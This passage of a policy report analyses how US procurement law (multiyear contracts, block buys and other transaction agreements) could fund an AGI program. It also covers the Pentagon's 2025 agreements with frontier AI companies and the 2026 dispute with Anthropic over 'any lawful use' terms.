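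A saving of 2 percent would justify the computing contract with the $1.5 billion fee only if the chance of stopping were below about 13 percent. With a saving of 8 percent, that chance could be as high as 43 percent. Both savings estimates come from aircraft that the military already knew how to build, so they may be a poor guide to savings on AI computing. Cloud companies give discounts to customers who commit for a year or more, but their prices can fall during the commitment.

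Congress has made the savings test easier to pass. Until 2015 the law required "substantial" savings. Congress then changed the word to "significant," which the negotiators of the change took to mean more than about $250 million. In December 2023 it let the Pentagon rely on industrial stability instead of savings. Two years later, section 804 of the fiscal 2026 authorization act removed the word "significant," so any saving is now enough.

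### Whether an AGI program would qualify

A Pentagon contract to invent AGI would fail most of the tests for a multiyear contract, but one to buy a fixed amount of computing could pass many of them.

| Test | Contract to build AGI | Contract for fixed computing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Savings or industrial stability | Probably fails, with no annual price for comparison | Passes if the company offers a discount for commitment |
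| Stable need | Fails, because research results change what the program needs | Passes for a minimum amount the Pentagon will use in any case |
| Stable funding | Passes if the agency head plans to keep requesting money | Passes on the same condition |
| Stable design | Fails | Passes for buildings and power equipment, doubtful for chips |
| Realistic costs | Fails | Passes for early years, doubtful for later ones |
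| National security | Passes | Passes |
| Fixed price and a record of deliveries, above $500 million | Fails | Passes if the company already sells the same product |

The design test is the hardest to meet. Agencies usually show that a design is stable by building and testing at least a few of the items, but a program can't do this for a system that hasn't been invented. For the same reason, there is no price from a finished item to support the cost estimate. A company might also refuse to promise AGI at a fixed price, or charge a lot for the risk.

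The funding test is easier to meet than it sounds, because it depends on whether the agency head is likely to request the money, not on whether Congress is likely to provide it. Even the agency's plans can change during a contract, as happened with the Navy's destroyers.

A "broad" authority for building AGI would therefore have to waive the tests of stable need, stable design and realistic costs, and probably the savings test. If all four were waived, the only findings left of the six would be that the agency intends to request the money and that the contract would benefit national security. The authority would also have to drop the requirements for a fixed price and a record of deliveries. Congress would then be approving a five-year commitment with very little of the evidence it normally requires.

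Existing law has a waiver, but it may not be broad enough for an AGI program. In "exceptional circumstances," the secretary or the under secretary for acquisition can certify a contract that does not meet all the conditions for certification. The contract would still need approval in two laws. Whether the waiver covers the basic findings is also unclear, because the law lists them a second time as requirements for using multiyear contracts at all. A drafter who wanted an exception for AGI would do better to write it into the bill than to rely on this waiver.

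The drafter could also limit the authority to computing capacity and pay for the research separately, with annual contracts or OTAs. The Pentagon would then need little more than an exception for changes in chip design. Section 804 has a model for this in its rules for missiles, which let manufacturers replace obsolete components during a contract if the Pentagon briefs Congress, with a testing plan, at least 180 days before the change. That is a long time for AI chips, so an AGI bill might need a shorter notice period.

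### Block buys

Congress has already allowed long contracts for designs that were not yet stable. In 1997 the Navy wanted one contract for its first four Virginia-class submarines, but it had not started building any of them and could not meet the requirement for a stable design. Congress allowed the contract through a special provision, and the arrangement later became known as block buy contracting.

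No permanent law governs block buys, so Congress sets the terms each time. A block buy can therefore last more than five years, and it does not have to meet the six findings or be approved in two laws. It is less likely to include a cancellation fee, and it allows bulk purchases of parts only if Congress authorizes them. The company may still recover some of its investment if the government ends the contract early for its own convenience.

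This flexibility would be useful for an AGI program, but each missing protection can reduce the savings because a company with less assurance of later orders will invest less. The Congressional Research Service expects block buys to save at most about as much as multiyear procurement, and less if they exclude bulk purchases.

Since the submarines, the Navy has used block buys for only a few programs, including the Littoral Combat Ship, a small, fast warship. In December 2010 it signed contracts with two shipbuilders for ten ships each, and it later added one more to each contract. In 2023 it retired one of the 22, the USS Sioux City, less than five years after the ship entered service. The contracts committed the Navy to a long production run while it still had little experience operating the ships, though they did not cause the ships' problems.

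### Renting computing as a service

Section 3501 covers property such as servers. If the Pentagon rented computing from a cloud company, it would be buying a service, which falls under a different section. That section of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* has no stable-design test and does not require a fixed price. Officials must find that the need will continue, that the service requires a large initial investment in equipment or specialized staff, and that a long contract will encourage competition and economical operation.

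A large AI data center could meet those tests, but the rule covers only five kinds of service: running and maintaining facilities, maintaining complex military equipment, specialized training, base services such as refuse collection, and environmental cleanup. Cloud computing is not on the list. A lawyer might argue that a data center is a military facility, but Congress could settle the question by adding computing to the list. That short amendment would give the Pentagon more usable authority for AI than a general instruction to sign "broad" contracts.

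Service contracts can last five years, but those above $500 million need specific approval by law. In 2017 Congress also created a pilot program for up to five contracts lasting up to ten years each, but only for the same kinds of service.

The rule also contains a principle for setting the cancellation ceiling. A company should not charge a larger share of a building's cost to the contract than the share of the building's useful commercial life that the contract covers. If the building in the computing example had a commercial life of 20 years, the company should charge a quarter of its $2.5 billion cost, or $625 million, to a five-year contract. The fee for stopping after two years would then fall from $1.5 billion to $375 million. The company could charge the full cost of chips that lost their commercial value in five years. The law suggests considering whether to give the government the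 right to take ownership by paying the unrecovered cost.

Civilian agencies have more freedom because the U.S. Code's *Multiyear contracts* provision in title 41 lets them sign contracts of up to five years for property or services, without limiting them to listed services or imposing a design test. The Energy Department could therefore sign a five-year cloud contract under current law if it needed the service for the full period and Congress gave it enough money. Funding could be a problem because the department must also set aside the estimated cost of ending the contract. In the $2 billion-a-year example, with the larger fee schedule in the first table, it would need about $4 billion in the first year.

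### The case for assured demand

Supporters of long contracts argue that companies build new capacity only when they can expect enough orders to pay for it. The Senate Armed Services Committee wrote in 2023 that multiyear contracts give industry a "clear demand signal" and help it plan for labor and materials. Briefing Papers' *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* reports that people often blame the lack of multiyear authority for low investment in the defense industry.

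On this view, the tests in section 3501 do not suit a new technology. The Pentagon must show a stable design and a record of deliveries before it can offer a long contract, but a company may need the contract before it will build the factory or data center. Waiving the tests would let the government share the risk when the company is deciding whether to invest.

The argument fits missiles better than computing. A missile factory has few possible customers besides the US military and its allies, so a cancelled order can leave it with nothing to make. A cloud company can rent a data center to someone else. The leading AI companies were already building on a large scale in 2024 without a promise of federal orders. Assured demand matters more for a facility that commercial customers would not want, such as one with expensive security for classified work. The government could reasonably insist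 on a lower cancellation ceiling for an ordinary data center.

The more of its purchases the Pentagon commits to in advance through long contracts, the more any later budget cut falls on programs with annual contracts, regardless of their importance. An AGI program with a large cancellation fee would be partly protected from such a cut even if its research had gone badly.

### The munitions contracts

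Munitions are the largest recent test of multiyear contracting, and permission alone did not produce quick contracts, even for weapons that companies were already making. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Congress used the fiscal 2023 authorization act to let the Pentagon sign multiyear contracts for 17 kinds of munition. The Pentagon did not make full use of this authority, partly because the projected savings were small. The Senate Armed Services Committee responded by proposing the industrial stability test that Congress adopted later in 2023. In August 2024, Senate appropriators complained of "continuing delays" in awarding contracts for six munitions they had approved for that year.

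Section 804 of the fiscal 2026 authorization act now requires the Pentagon to request multiyear authority for any major system that has been approved for full-rate production and that it plans to keep producing at that rate for at least five years. It also authorizes multiyear contracts for at least ten missile systems and reduces the number of certifications they need. Vallone, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Key Elements of the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, describe this as a change "from exception to default" and warn of friction with the appropriations committees.

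The Pentagon asked for authority and up to $28.8 billion to buy 13 munitions under multiyear contracts in fiscal 2026. The statement accompanying the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026* criticized the Pentagon for not showing that each munition met the requirements and not finding the money to pay for them. Congress approved eight of the 13, on condition that the next budget request followed the rules, and provided more than $6.3 billion for the whole group. It also ordered reports twice a year on projected and realized savings. If the Pentagon complies, Congress will get some of the evidence that GAO could not find in 2008.

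The Senate Appropriations Committee proposed $40.6 billion of new multiyear contracts for fiscal 2027, covering weapons such as Patriot interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles. But it warned the Pentagon not to treat multiyear authority as a cure for every program, especially those that "lack design maturity or proven production ability." A program to build AGI has neither a mature design nor proven production ability. The committee added that long contracts without enough money in the regular budget would take up a growing share of the Pentagon's funds and leave less room for unforeseen needs.

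The House authorization bill, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), also favors established designs. It would allow multiyear contracts for destroyers, oilers and three kinds of aircraft, including the F-35, all of which suppliers already make.

Both fiscal 2027 defense bills were still unfinished in mid-November 2026. The House Armed Services Committee had approved its authorization bill in June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026), and House appropriators released their spending bill the same month (Insinna, *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*, 2026). By August, three of the four committees responsible for the bills had completed their versions (McDougall, *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget*, 2026). The Senate spending bill was still a committee draft on November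 15 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense*, 2026). The $40.6 billion was therefore still a proposal six weeks into the fiscal year it was meant to fund. A Pentagon contract of more than $500 million for AGI computing would depend on the same two bills, so a delay in either would delay the contract.

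## Awarding an other transaction agreement

Before the Pentagon awards a prototype other transaction agreement worth more than $500 million, one senior official must make a written finding and the Pentagon must notify the congressional defense committees 30 days in advance. A Pentagon multiyear contract of the same size needs approval in two separate laws. Officials also have much more freedom to choose the company and write the terms of an other transaction agreement, because the Federal Acquisition Regulation does not apply, but they still need money that Congress has appropriated.

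### How the authority grew

The term "other transaction" comes from the 1958 law that created NASA, which let the agency use contracts, leases, cooperative agreements "or other transactions." In 1989 Congress gave a similar power to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which develops breakthrough technologies for the military. At first the power was temporary and covered only research. Congress later made it permanent, extended it to the whole Pentagon and added prototypes and production, according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025).

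The Pentagon now has three kinds of OTA. A research OTA pays for basic, applied or advanced research. A prototype OTA pays a company to develop a prototype and test whether it suits military use. A production OTA pays for larger quantities once the prototype has succeeded. An AGI program might use a research OTA to study new training methods, a prototype OTA to adapt a model for intelligence analysts, and a production OTA to supply the finished system to the whole department.

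The Pentagon obligated $1.8 billion through prototype and production OTAs in fiscal 2016 and over $18 billion in fiscal 2024. The total had already reached nearly $17 billion in 2021, when the Army obligated $3.4 billion for a COVID-19 vaccine. It fell to about $11.8 billion in 2022 and then rose again. Prototype OTAs accounted for 90 percent of the money from 2021 through 2024.

The growth is good evidence that officials and companies like OTAs, but it is little help in judging their results. GAO found that the Pentagon does not know how many of its prototypes have led to production.

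### What counts as a prototype

Section 4022 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, governs prototype OTAs. It defines prototypes broadly, including a proof of concept, a business process, agile software development and a new military use for commercial technology, so a company does not have to build a physical object or invent anything. But the project must be directly relevant to making Pentagon personnel more effective or to improving equipment that the military uses or plans to acquire.

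An AI company adapting its commercial model for military planners would easily meet this definition. A program to build AGI for the whole country is a harder case, though the Pentagon could argue that a system better than humans at every task would improve everything the military does. Still, a drafter who also wanted the program to serve civilian science would do better to say so in the bill.

The company could include the computing it needs for a prototype in its price, but the Pentagon could not use section 4022 simply to build an ordinary data center, because that is not a prototype. A pilot program lets the Pentagon test new ways of constructing military facilities, with no more than two new projects a year and $300 million in total, which is 3 percent of the cost of a $10 billion data center. The House authorization bill for fiscal 2027 would repeal the program.

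### Four ways to qualify

The Pentagon can sign a prototype OTA only if the project meets one of four conditions:

- A nontraditional defense contractor or a nonprofit research institution takes part to a significant extent.
- Every significant participant is a small business or a nontraditional defense contractor.
- Sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
- The agency's senior procurement executive finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify an OTA, because it allows an arrangement that would not work under a contract or brings in suppliers that a contract could not.

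A nontraditional defense contractor is a company that has done no Pentagon work under the full federal cost accounting standards for at least a year. The company's size doesn't matter. GAO lists Microsoft as nontraditional, with $1.7 billion in OTA obligations over four years. An AI company that has sold the Pentagon only commercial products would probably qualify too, so an AGI program would rarely have to rely on any condition other than the first.

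The fiscal 2026 authorization act will probably increase the number of nontraditional contractors. It raised the threshold for full coverage by the accounting standards from $50 million to $100 million, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), so fewer contracts will disqualify a company from nontraditional status.

Traditional contractors can meet the first condition by bringing in a nontraditional partner. The Pentagon's guide to OTAs lets officials count a partner's role as significant if it supplies a key new technology or does a large part of the work. About 94 percent of OTA money from 2021 through 2024 went to agreements that cited significant nontraditional participation. Yet a traditional contractor, such as Raytheon or Lockheed Martin, was the lead contractor in most of the 18 weapons programs GAO examined.

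Under the cost-sharing condition, a company and its investors would have to provide $300 million of the cost of a $900 million prototype. They generally could not count money spent before the agreement took effect, so an AI company could not count what it spent on a training run last year. They could count money spent after negotiations began if the company spent it in anticipation of the agreement and the responsible official approves it in writing.

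### Who has to approve

The level of approval depends on the most the Pentagon expects to pay, including all options.

| Agreement | Who approves | What the official must find | Notice to the defense committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, up to $100 million | An authorized agreements officer | The project meets one of the four conditions | None |
| Prototype, above $100 million and up to $500 million | Head of the contracting activity | The same, and an OTA is essential to the project's success | None |
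| Prototype, above $500 million | The agency's senior procurement executive | The same, and an OTA is essential to critical national security objectives | 30 days before |
| Follow-on production, above $100 million | A senior acquisition official, such as an under secretary | The prototype met one of the conditions, the award meets the follow-on rules, and the authority is essential to critical national security objectives | At the time |

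The directors of DARPA, the Missile Defense Agency and the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, can approve their own agencies' agreements at every level.

Congress has relaxed these rules over time. In 2017 it doubled the dollar thresholds and told the Pentagon to prefer OTAs in science and prototyping programs. Until December 2024, only an under secretary of defense could approve most prototypes above $500 million. Since 2022, a later production award has not counted toward the prototype's total. The Pentagon could therefore sign a $90 million AI prototype agreement without telling Congress beforehand, even if success might lead to a $5 billion production award.

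In March 2020 Congress went further for the pandemic by letting the Pentagon delegate approvals to lower officials and notify Congress after the fact. The sponsor of an urgent AGI program might ask for the same terms, although they would save little more than 30 days on the largest agreements.

### Negotiating the terms

A FAR contract comes with standard clauses. With an OTA, officials and the company start from what GAO calls a "blank sheet of paper" and negotiate every term, including who owns the results, when the government pays and what happens if the work fails.

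Suppose the Pentagon wants an AI system that finds flaws in the Pentagon's software. Officials publish a description of the problem, and companies reply with proposals or present their ideas in person. After officials choose a company, they can send it a draft agreement, and the two sides can revise the description of the work together. In a competition for a FAR contract, officials generally can't talk freely with bidders once they have published the request for proposals. Being able to talk freely is useful for AI because officials may not know what a model can do until its developer shows them.

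The Pentagon can also award the work through a consortium, a group of companies, universities and nonprofits with a shared specialty. A managing organization sends the Pentagon's request to members and handles much of the paperwork for a fee. About half of the prototype money from 2021 through 2024 went through consortia. They would suit an AGI program that needed many small suppliers of sensors or software tools, but the Pentagon could directly approach the few companies able to train the largest models.

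Negotiable terms can also leave the government worse off. Under a FAR contract, generally only the government can end the work on its own initiative. Pentagon officials told GAO that some OTAs let a company withdraw without the government's consent. An AI company with that right could leave halfway through a program and take its best researchers. Congress could guard against this by requiring every large agreement to include a minimum notice period or a right for the government to keep using what it has paid for.

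### From prototype to production

A company that completes a prototype can receive the production work without a new competition if the Pentagon used competitive procedures to choose the participants for the prototype and decides that the prototype succeeded. The production award can be an OTA or a FAR contract, and officials can make it even if the original request for proposals didn't mention production. In a consortium, the Pentagon can move one successful project into production before the others are finished.

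Section 4022 sets no test for whether a prototype has succeeded. That would be a serious gap for AGI, because the Commission's definition contains two different tests. An official's judgment that a prototype had succeeded could lead the Pentagon to award billions of dollars of work without competition. A drafter could reduce this risk by requiring the Pentagon to write the tests into the prototype agreement and have someone outside the program run them.

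These awards can be very large. The Army, for example, gave Microsoft a ten-year production OTA worth up to $21.9 billion to adapt a commercial augmented-reality headset for soldiers, though the agreement committed the Army to spending very little of that. Hardware and software problems delayed the program, and the Army cut it back. By April 2025 it had obligated about $1.4 billion and was planning a new competition to prototype the next version.

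Only two of the 18 weapons programs in GAO's sample planned to use follow-on production authority, while ten had moved or planned to move to FAR contracts for more development before production. Another two planned to deliver everything through prototype OTAs, and four had not decided. Officials said complex hardware is often not ready for production when the prototype project ends. They considered smaller software projects a better fit for the authority, which suggests it would be more useful for an AI application than for a new kind of data center.

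### Which rules fall away and which remain

| Subject | Ordinary FAR contract | Prototype OTA |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Full and open, with exceptions listed in law | Competitive procedures "to the maximum extent practicable" |
| Certified cost or pricing data | Required above a dollar threshold, with exceptions for commercial products and others | Only if the parties agree |
| Cost accounting standards | Required on large noncommercial contracts, with exceptions | Only if the parties agree |
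| Patents and technical data | Statutes and standard clauses set each side's rights | Negotiated |
| Disputes | The Contract Disputes Act sets the process | The agreement sets the process |
| Payment in advance | Restricted | Allowed |

Procurement ethics law, criminal fraud law and security rules still apply to other transaction agreements. The ethics law bans leaking bid information and restricts officials who discuss jobs with bidders. Agreements above $5 million must normally let GAO examine the company's records, with exceptions for companies new to government audits.

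Appropriations law also applies to OTAs, and it is the most important limit for an AGI program. Signing an OTA creates an obligation, just as signing a contract does, and section 4022 does not exempt officials from the Antideficiency Act.

An OTA can last longer than a multiyear contract, as the ten-year headset agreement did, and the Pentagon does not have to make the six findings required for multiyear procurement. But it must either have the money for the later years already or make those years depend on future appropriations. If an AI company insisted on a $1.5 billion fee for early termination, the Pentagon would need $1.5 billion of budget authority when it signed, because the law that lets it leave such fees unfunded applies to multiyear contracts, not OTAs. An OTA is therefore a poor substitute for multiyear authority if the company's main worry is that Congress will stop paying.

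### Energy, intelligence and other agencies

The Energy Department, which already runs the Genesis Mission, has its own authority to use OTAs under section 7256 of title 42. It can use them for research, development and demonstration projects when an ordinary contract or grant would not be feasible or appropriate. As far as practicable, the department must choose companies competitively and pay no more than half the cost. An AI company would therefore be expected to contribute more than under the Pentagon's one-third condition, which it could avoid by qualifying as a nontraditional contractor.

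The Energy Department's other transaction authority has no provision for follow-on production. The department could pay a company to demonstrate a new AI system for its laboratories, but it would need a separate legal basis to buy the system in quantity without another competition. The authority also expires on September 30, 2030. An AGI program planned for fiscal 2028 through 2032 would outlast the authority by two years unless Congress extended it.

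In December 2022 Congress let the director of national intelligence and the agencies under the director use the Pentagon's rules for research and prototypes, but capped each agreement at $75 million. That is enough to test an existing AI model on classified data but far too little to train one of the largest models. The National Security Agency and several other intelligence agencies are part of the Pentagon, so the secretary of defense can also authorize their officials to use section 4022, which has no dollar cap.

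The Department of Homeland Security has prototype authority too, but Congress has kept it temporary. In 2022 Congress changed the end date from 2017 to 2024, according to a note in the U.S. Code. The Commerce Department's authority under the CHIPS Act covers semiconductors. Of the agencies likely to run an AGI program, the Pentagon has by far the most complete authority, because its powers are permanent and extend from research to production. If Congress preferred the Energy Department, it would need to give the department production authority and set a later end date for its powers.

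### Do OTAs attract companies and save time?

Supporters of OTAs argue that the government loses good suppliers by insisting on the FAR. Nontraditional companies have told GAO that they worry about losing their intellectual property, waiting too long for an award and building an accounting system that only the government requires. An official at the Space Development Agency, which buys military satellites and planned to field more than 100 of them by 2026, said OTAs helped it attract and keep companies that would not otherwise work with it. The agency wrote agreements that resembled commercial contracts.

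This is an official's opinion of their own program, but companies' trouble with FAR contracts is easier to confirm. Two Army programs had difficulty when nontraditional suppliers moving from OTAs to FAR contracts lacked an approved accounting system. In one, the lead contractor solved the problem by buying the supplier.

Officials also used this flexibility to change projects already under way. One program reopened its competition to add a deliverable. Another Pentagon agency used a prototype OTA and then a production OTA for a secure, cloud-based system, which it adjusted to suit several offices. Its officials said a FAR contract would have been too restrictive. AI projects often need similar changes because a new model can make the original plan obsolete within months.

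The time it takes to award an OTA varies widely. Officials in GAO's 2025 sample took from about one month to 16 months. An earlier GAO review of 11 prototype OTAs found that awards took 45 to 370 days, and awards for COVID-19 vaccines took between 27 days and eight months. An AI company could therefore wait anywhere from a few weeks to more than a year to start work.

Most of the officials GAO interviewed thought they had saved time. One said companies usually take one to two months to submit proposals for an OTA, compared with three to six for a FAR contract. Several Army officials said internal reviews were at least two months shorter. The Space Force expected to spend five months choosing companies for a satellite control system but saved two to three months, partly by hearing presentations instead of reading long proposals.

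These are estimates because no program awarded the same work both ways. GAO also did not choose its sample to represent all OTAs. Some of the time saved is later lost. One program needed up to three extra months to meet FAR requirements when it left its OTA.

The Pentagon's guide calls it a myth that OTAs are always faster. Every term is negotiable, so the parties can take longer to agree than they would with standard clauses. An agency that keeps its usual selection and approval process also saves little time. Negotiations over an AGI agreement would be especially likely to take long, because the company and the government would have to settle who owns the model, who is liable for accidents and what limits apply to the model's use.

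The Pentagon may also lack enough experienced staff to write OTAs. Officials need experience because they cannot rely on the FAR's standard protections, and one part of the Pentagon told GAO that it had turned down requests for production OTAs because it had too few such officials. A bill that funded $10 billion of AI agreements but not the people to negotiate them would leave the government at a disadvantage against the companies' lawyers.

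Awarding an agreement quickly does not make the technology ready. In 2019 the Army used an OTA to develop a longer-range howitzer, but the new gun tube and turret could not withstand repeated firing, and the Army canceled the program in 2023. GAO attributed the failure mainly to immature technology, not to the OTA. Pentagon officials told GAO that even a well-written agreement cannot make up for poor program planning.

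### The 2025 orders and the fiscal 2026 act

On March 6, 2025, the secretary of defense told the department to use OTAs by default for programs on its software pathway, a set of procedures for releasing software quickly and in small steps. Many AI programs would fall under this instruction. In April, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Pentagon to prefer OTAs for acquisitions more generally. Neither document changed section 4022, so officials still have to meet one of its four conditions.

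The fiscal 2026 authorization act expanded the Pentagon's use of commercial solutions openings, in which an agency publishes a general call for solutions and chooses among the proposals after experts review them. The Pentagon could previously use them only for "innovative" commercial products and services. Section 1823 removed that limit and let the Pentagon award follow-on production work without another competition.

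In Nextgov's *NDAA*, Jeremy Burkhart, a lawyer who advises contractors, said this could bring a "monumental shift" in defense buying. He added that the awards can be OTAs, which would make them more attractive to companies. Crowell & Moring was more restrained, noting that the Pentagon must still justify a sole-source award.

For an AGI program, the change could matter more for computing than for research. Ordinary cloud capacity is hard to describe as innovative or a prototype, but it is clearly a commercial service. The Pentagon could hold an open call, choose a cloud company for a small first contract and then give it a much larger one without competition. To make the award as an OTA, officials would still need a law that allowed one. An unofficial copy of the U.S. Code checked in March 2026 lists no amendment to section 4022 from the fiscal 2026 act, so the four conditions appear to be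 unchanged.

The act also made permanent the Pentagon's authority to buy software, hardware and services by subscription or by usage, according to Mondaq's *FY2026 NDAA aims to bolster commercial acquisition*. Paying for computing by the hour suits a program whose needs change quickly, though it gives a cloud company less reason to build a new data center. Another provision named OTAs among the tools for supporting defense suppliers through the Industrial Base Fund. The Pentagon can use the new powers in that provision only with money Congress appropriates specifically for them, and they expire on December 31, 2035.

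Section 1826 of the act weakens the argument for OTAs because it exempts nontraditional contractors from several cost rules even when they sign ordinary contracts. These companies may no longer need an OTA to avoid those rules, but they might still want one to negotiate ownership of their technology or the right to leave.

### The House proposal for fiscal 2027

Section 823 of the House authorization bill, in the committee version published by Bill Sponsor, would replace the four conditions in section 4022. The official signing the agreement would have to find only one of the following:

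- The OTA allows an innovative business arrangement that a contract would not.
- The prototype is innovative and easier to acquire through an OTA.
- The OTA is likely to deliver the capability faster than other methods.
- The OTA would strengthen the defense industry in a way that a contract could not.

Officials would have to consider nontraditional participation and private cost sharing where these added value, but neither would be enough to qualify a project. The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027 Chairman's Mark* describes the aim as basing an award's financial terms mainly on performance, speed and military need, with cost sharing left voluntary.

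The amendment would change little for a leading AI company, which can probably qualify already. It would mainly benefit traditional contractors, who could receive an OTA without having a nontraditional partner or paying a third of the cost. The speed test would be particularly easy to pass, because the official only has to expect a faster result. The Pentagon's guide gives reason to question that expectation, so Congress could ask officials to compare the OTA's likely schedule with a specific alternative's.

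Section 833 of the same bill would let the official in charge of a group of related programs move up to 10 percent of the group's research funding into procurement for a product developed under an OTA. Currently, a program that develops a prototype with research money can't simply use what is left to buy the finished product. The product would have to be nearly ready for use, and the official would have to notify Congress 15 days before the transfer. An official with $2 billion of research funding could move up to $200 million, which could pay for an early rollout of an AI application while the program waited for the next budget.

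The House passed the bill by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The House started from the committee's text and allowed votes on up to 320 amendments. The Senate had its own bill, but a July 14 motion to limit debate on taking it up received 50 of the 60 votes it needed. In its *FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, the American Subcontractors Association expected the Senate to return to the bill in the fall and both chambers to vote on a compromise after the midterm elections.

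Since fiscal 1977, Congress has enacted defense authorization acts an average of 45 days into the fiscal year, so a vote soon after the midterms would not be unusually late. But the House text also includes an unrelated bill on voter eligibility, which is harder for the two chambers to settle than the rules for OTAs.

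## The Pentagon's agreements with frontier AI companies

The Pentagon has used prototype OTAs with companies that an AGI program would probably want to hire. In June and July 2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which develop some of the most advanced ("frontier") AI models. By March 2026 it had canceled its contracts with Anthropic, after the two sides failed to agree on how the military could use the company's models.

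### What the Pentagon signed

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced that the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows," in which an AI model carries out a series of steps with little supervision. The Pentagon would also get access to the companies' language models and cloud infrastructure, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms*.

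All four agreements are prototype OTAs, according to HigherGov, a site that republishes federal award data. It lists OpenAI's agreement as *HQ08832590012*, Google's as *HQ08832590013* and Anthropic's as *HQ08832590014*. It lists the fourth, *HQ08832590015*, under a company called AIQ Phase instead of xAI. AIQ Phase is almost certainly the name under which xAI signed, because the Pentagon announced only four companies and the other three have their own records.

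The records for OpenAI, Anthropic and AIQ Phase all cite significant participation by a nontraditional defense contractor as the legal basis. They list all three companies as large businesses exempt from the cost accounting standards and report no private cost sharing. The Pentagon therefore used the easiest of the four conditions for a prototype OTA.

All four awards are recorded as competed through a general call for proposals. The records don't show how many companies applied, so it's hard to tell how strong the competition was. The "competed" label still matters because it keeps follow-on production authority available.

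In its award notices, the Pentagon valued each agreement at $200 million but obligated only $1,999,998, about 1 percent, from fiscal 2025 research funds. It could spend up to another $198 million on each agreement, but the companies had no right to that money. By March 31, 2026, the Pentagon had extended OpenAI's agreement by a year, to June 2027, and increased the amount obligated by one dollar. Public records can omit classified spending, so OpenAI may have received more.

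The $200 million headline figure for OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon is misleading. In October 2025, US Cyber Command signed a one-year, $3.5 million OTA with OpenAI for training on its AI platform, according to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*. Cyber Command obligated the full amount, which was 75 percent more than the Pentagon had obligated under the $200 million agreement.

### What the released documents contain

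The Pentagon did not publish the agreements. The Intercept, a news site, sued under the Freedom of Information Act with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. It reported on them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* in September 2026, more than a year after the Pentagon signed the agreements. The companies took on more tasks as the work progressed, but the government removed the descriptions of the new ones, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

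The clearest terms in all four agreements concern information sharing. The Pentagon can give the companies test datasets, briefings on military missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies comment on those plans and brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and where the technology is heading. They must also forecast the risks of their upcoming models, to help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise." Google also agreed to report on how adversaries use AI.

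This exchange could be worth more to the government than the prototypes, because an agency would learn a lot about how close the companies were to AGI from regular briefings by their engineers. But the companies have an interest in what they report. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the companies have offered little evidence for their risk forecasts and tend to stress risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race. She wants independent assessors to do this work. In the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks*, she had said of the original awards that independent assessment had always been a core requirement for military systems.

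The Intercept's account describes no terms on follow-on production, data rights or termination, though the agreements' redacted passages may contain them. Such terms would be especially useful to anyone designing an AGI program.

Data rights determine whether the Pentagon can repair, retrain or upgrade a system without the company that made it. The Pentagon published a guide to this problem in August 2025, a month after it signed the last of the four agreements. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* traces the Pentagon's concern to aircraft such as the C-17 and F-22, for which it had not bought enough technical data, which limited its choices for maintaining them. An AI model that the Pentagon can use only through a company's cloud would create the same dependence, and the Pentagon would have no copy to maintain if the company withdrew the model.

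Termination rights determine what happens when the Pentagon and a company disagree. Trope cites Project Maven, in which Google used AI to identify objects in military drone footage. More than 3,000 Google employees asked the company to cancel the work, but Google finished the contract and declined to seek another. If the ordinary procurement rules had applied, Google would have had to keep working while it pursued a claim against the Pentagon. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) explains that with an OTA, the agreement itself has to settle such questions.

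### The demand for "any lawful use"

Anthropic's agreements with the Pentagon always limited how the military could use its model, Claude. By January 2026 the Pentagon could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The limits were purely contractual, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the military used the model. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security risk at the time, and while they were in force it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

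In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing wider use of Claude through GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI portal. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its limits and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses." On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this a general policy, ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. According to Tillipman, they had 180 days to do so.

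Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic also argued that existing law was not written to address the surveillance that AI makes possible. From early December to early March, Amodei and Under Secretary Emil Michael traded emails and draft contract language.

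On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a status meant for suppliers that might expose military systems to sabotage or spying. The Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act, the law behind the DX rating, to make Anthropic provide its services without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that the company is both dangerous and essential.

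Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred defense contractors from doing business with the company. The Pentagon then canceled its contracts with Anthropic. But it required the company to keep providing Claude for up to six months, as Anthropic pointed out in court, and continued to negotiate.

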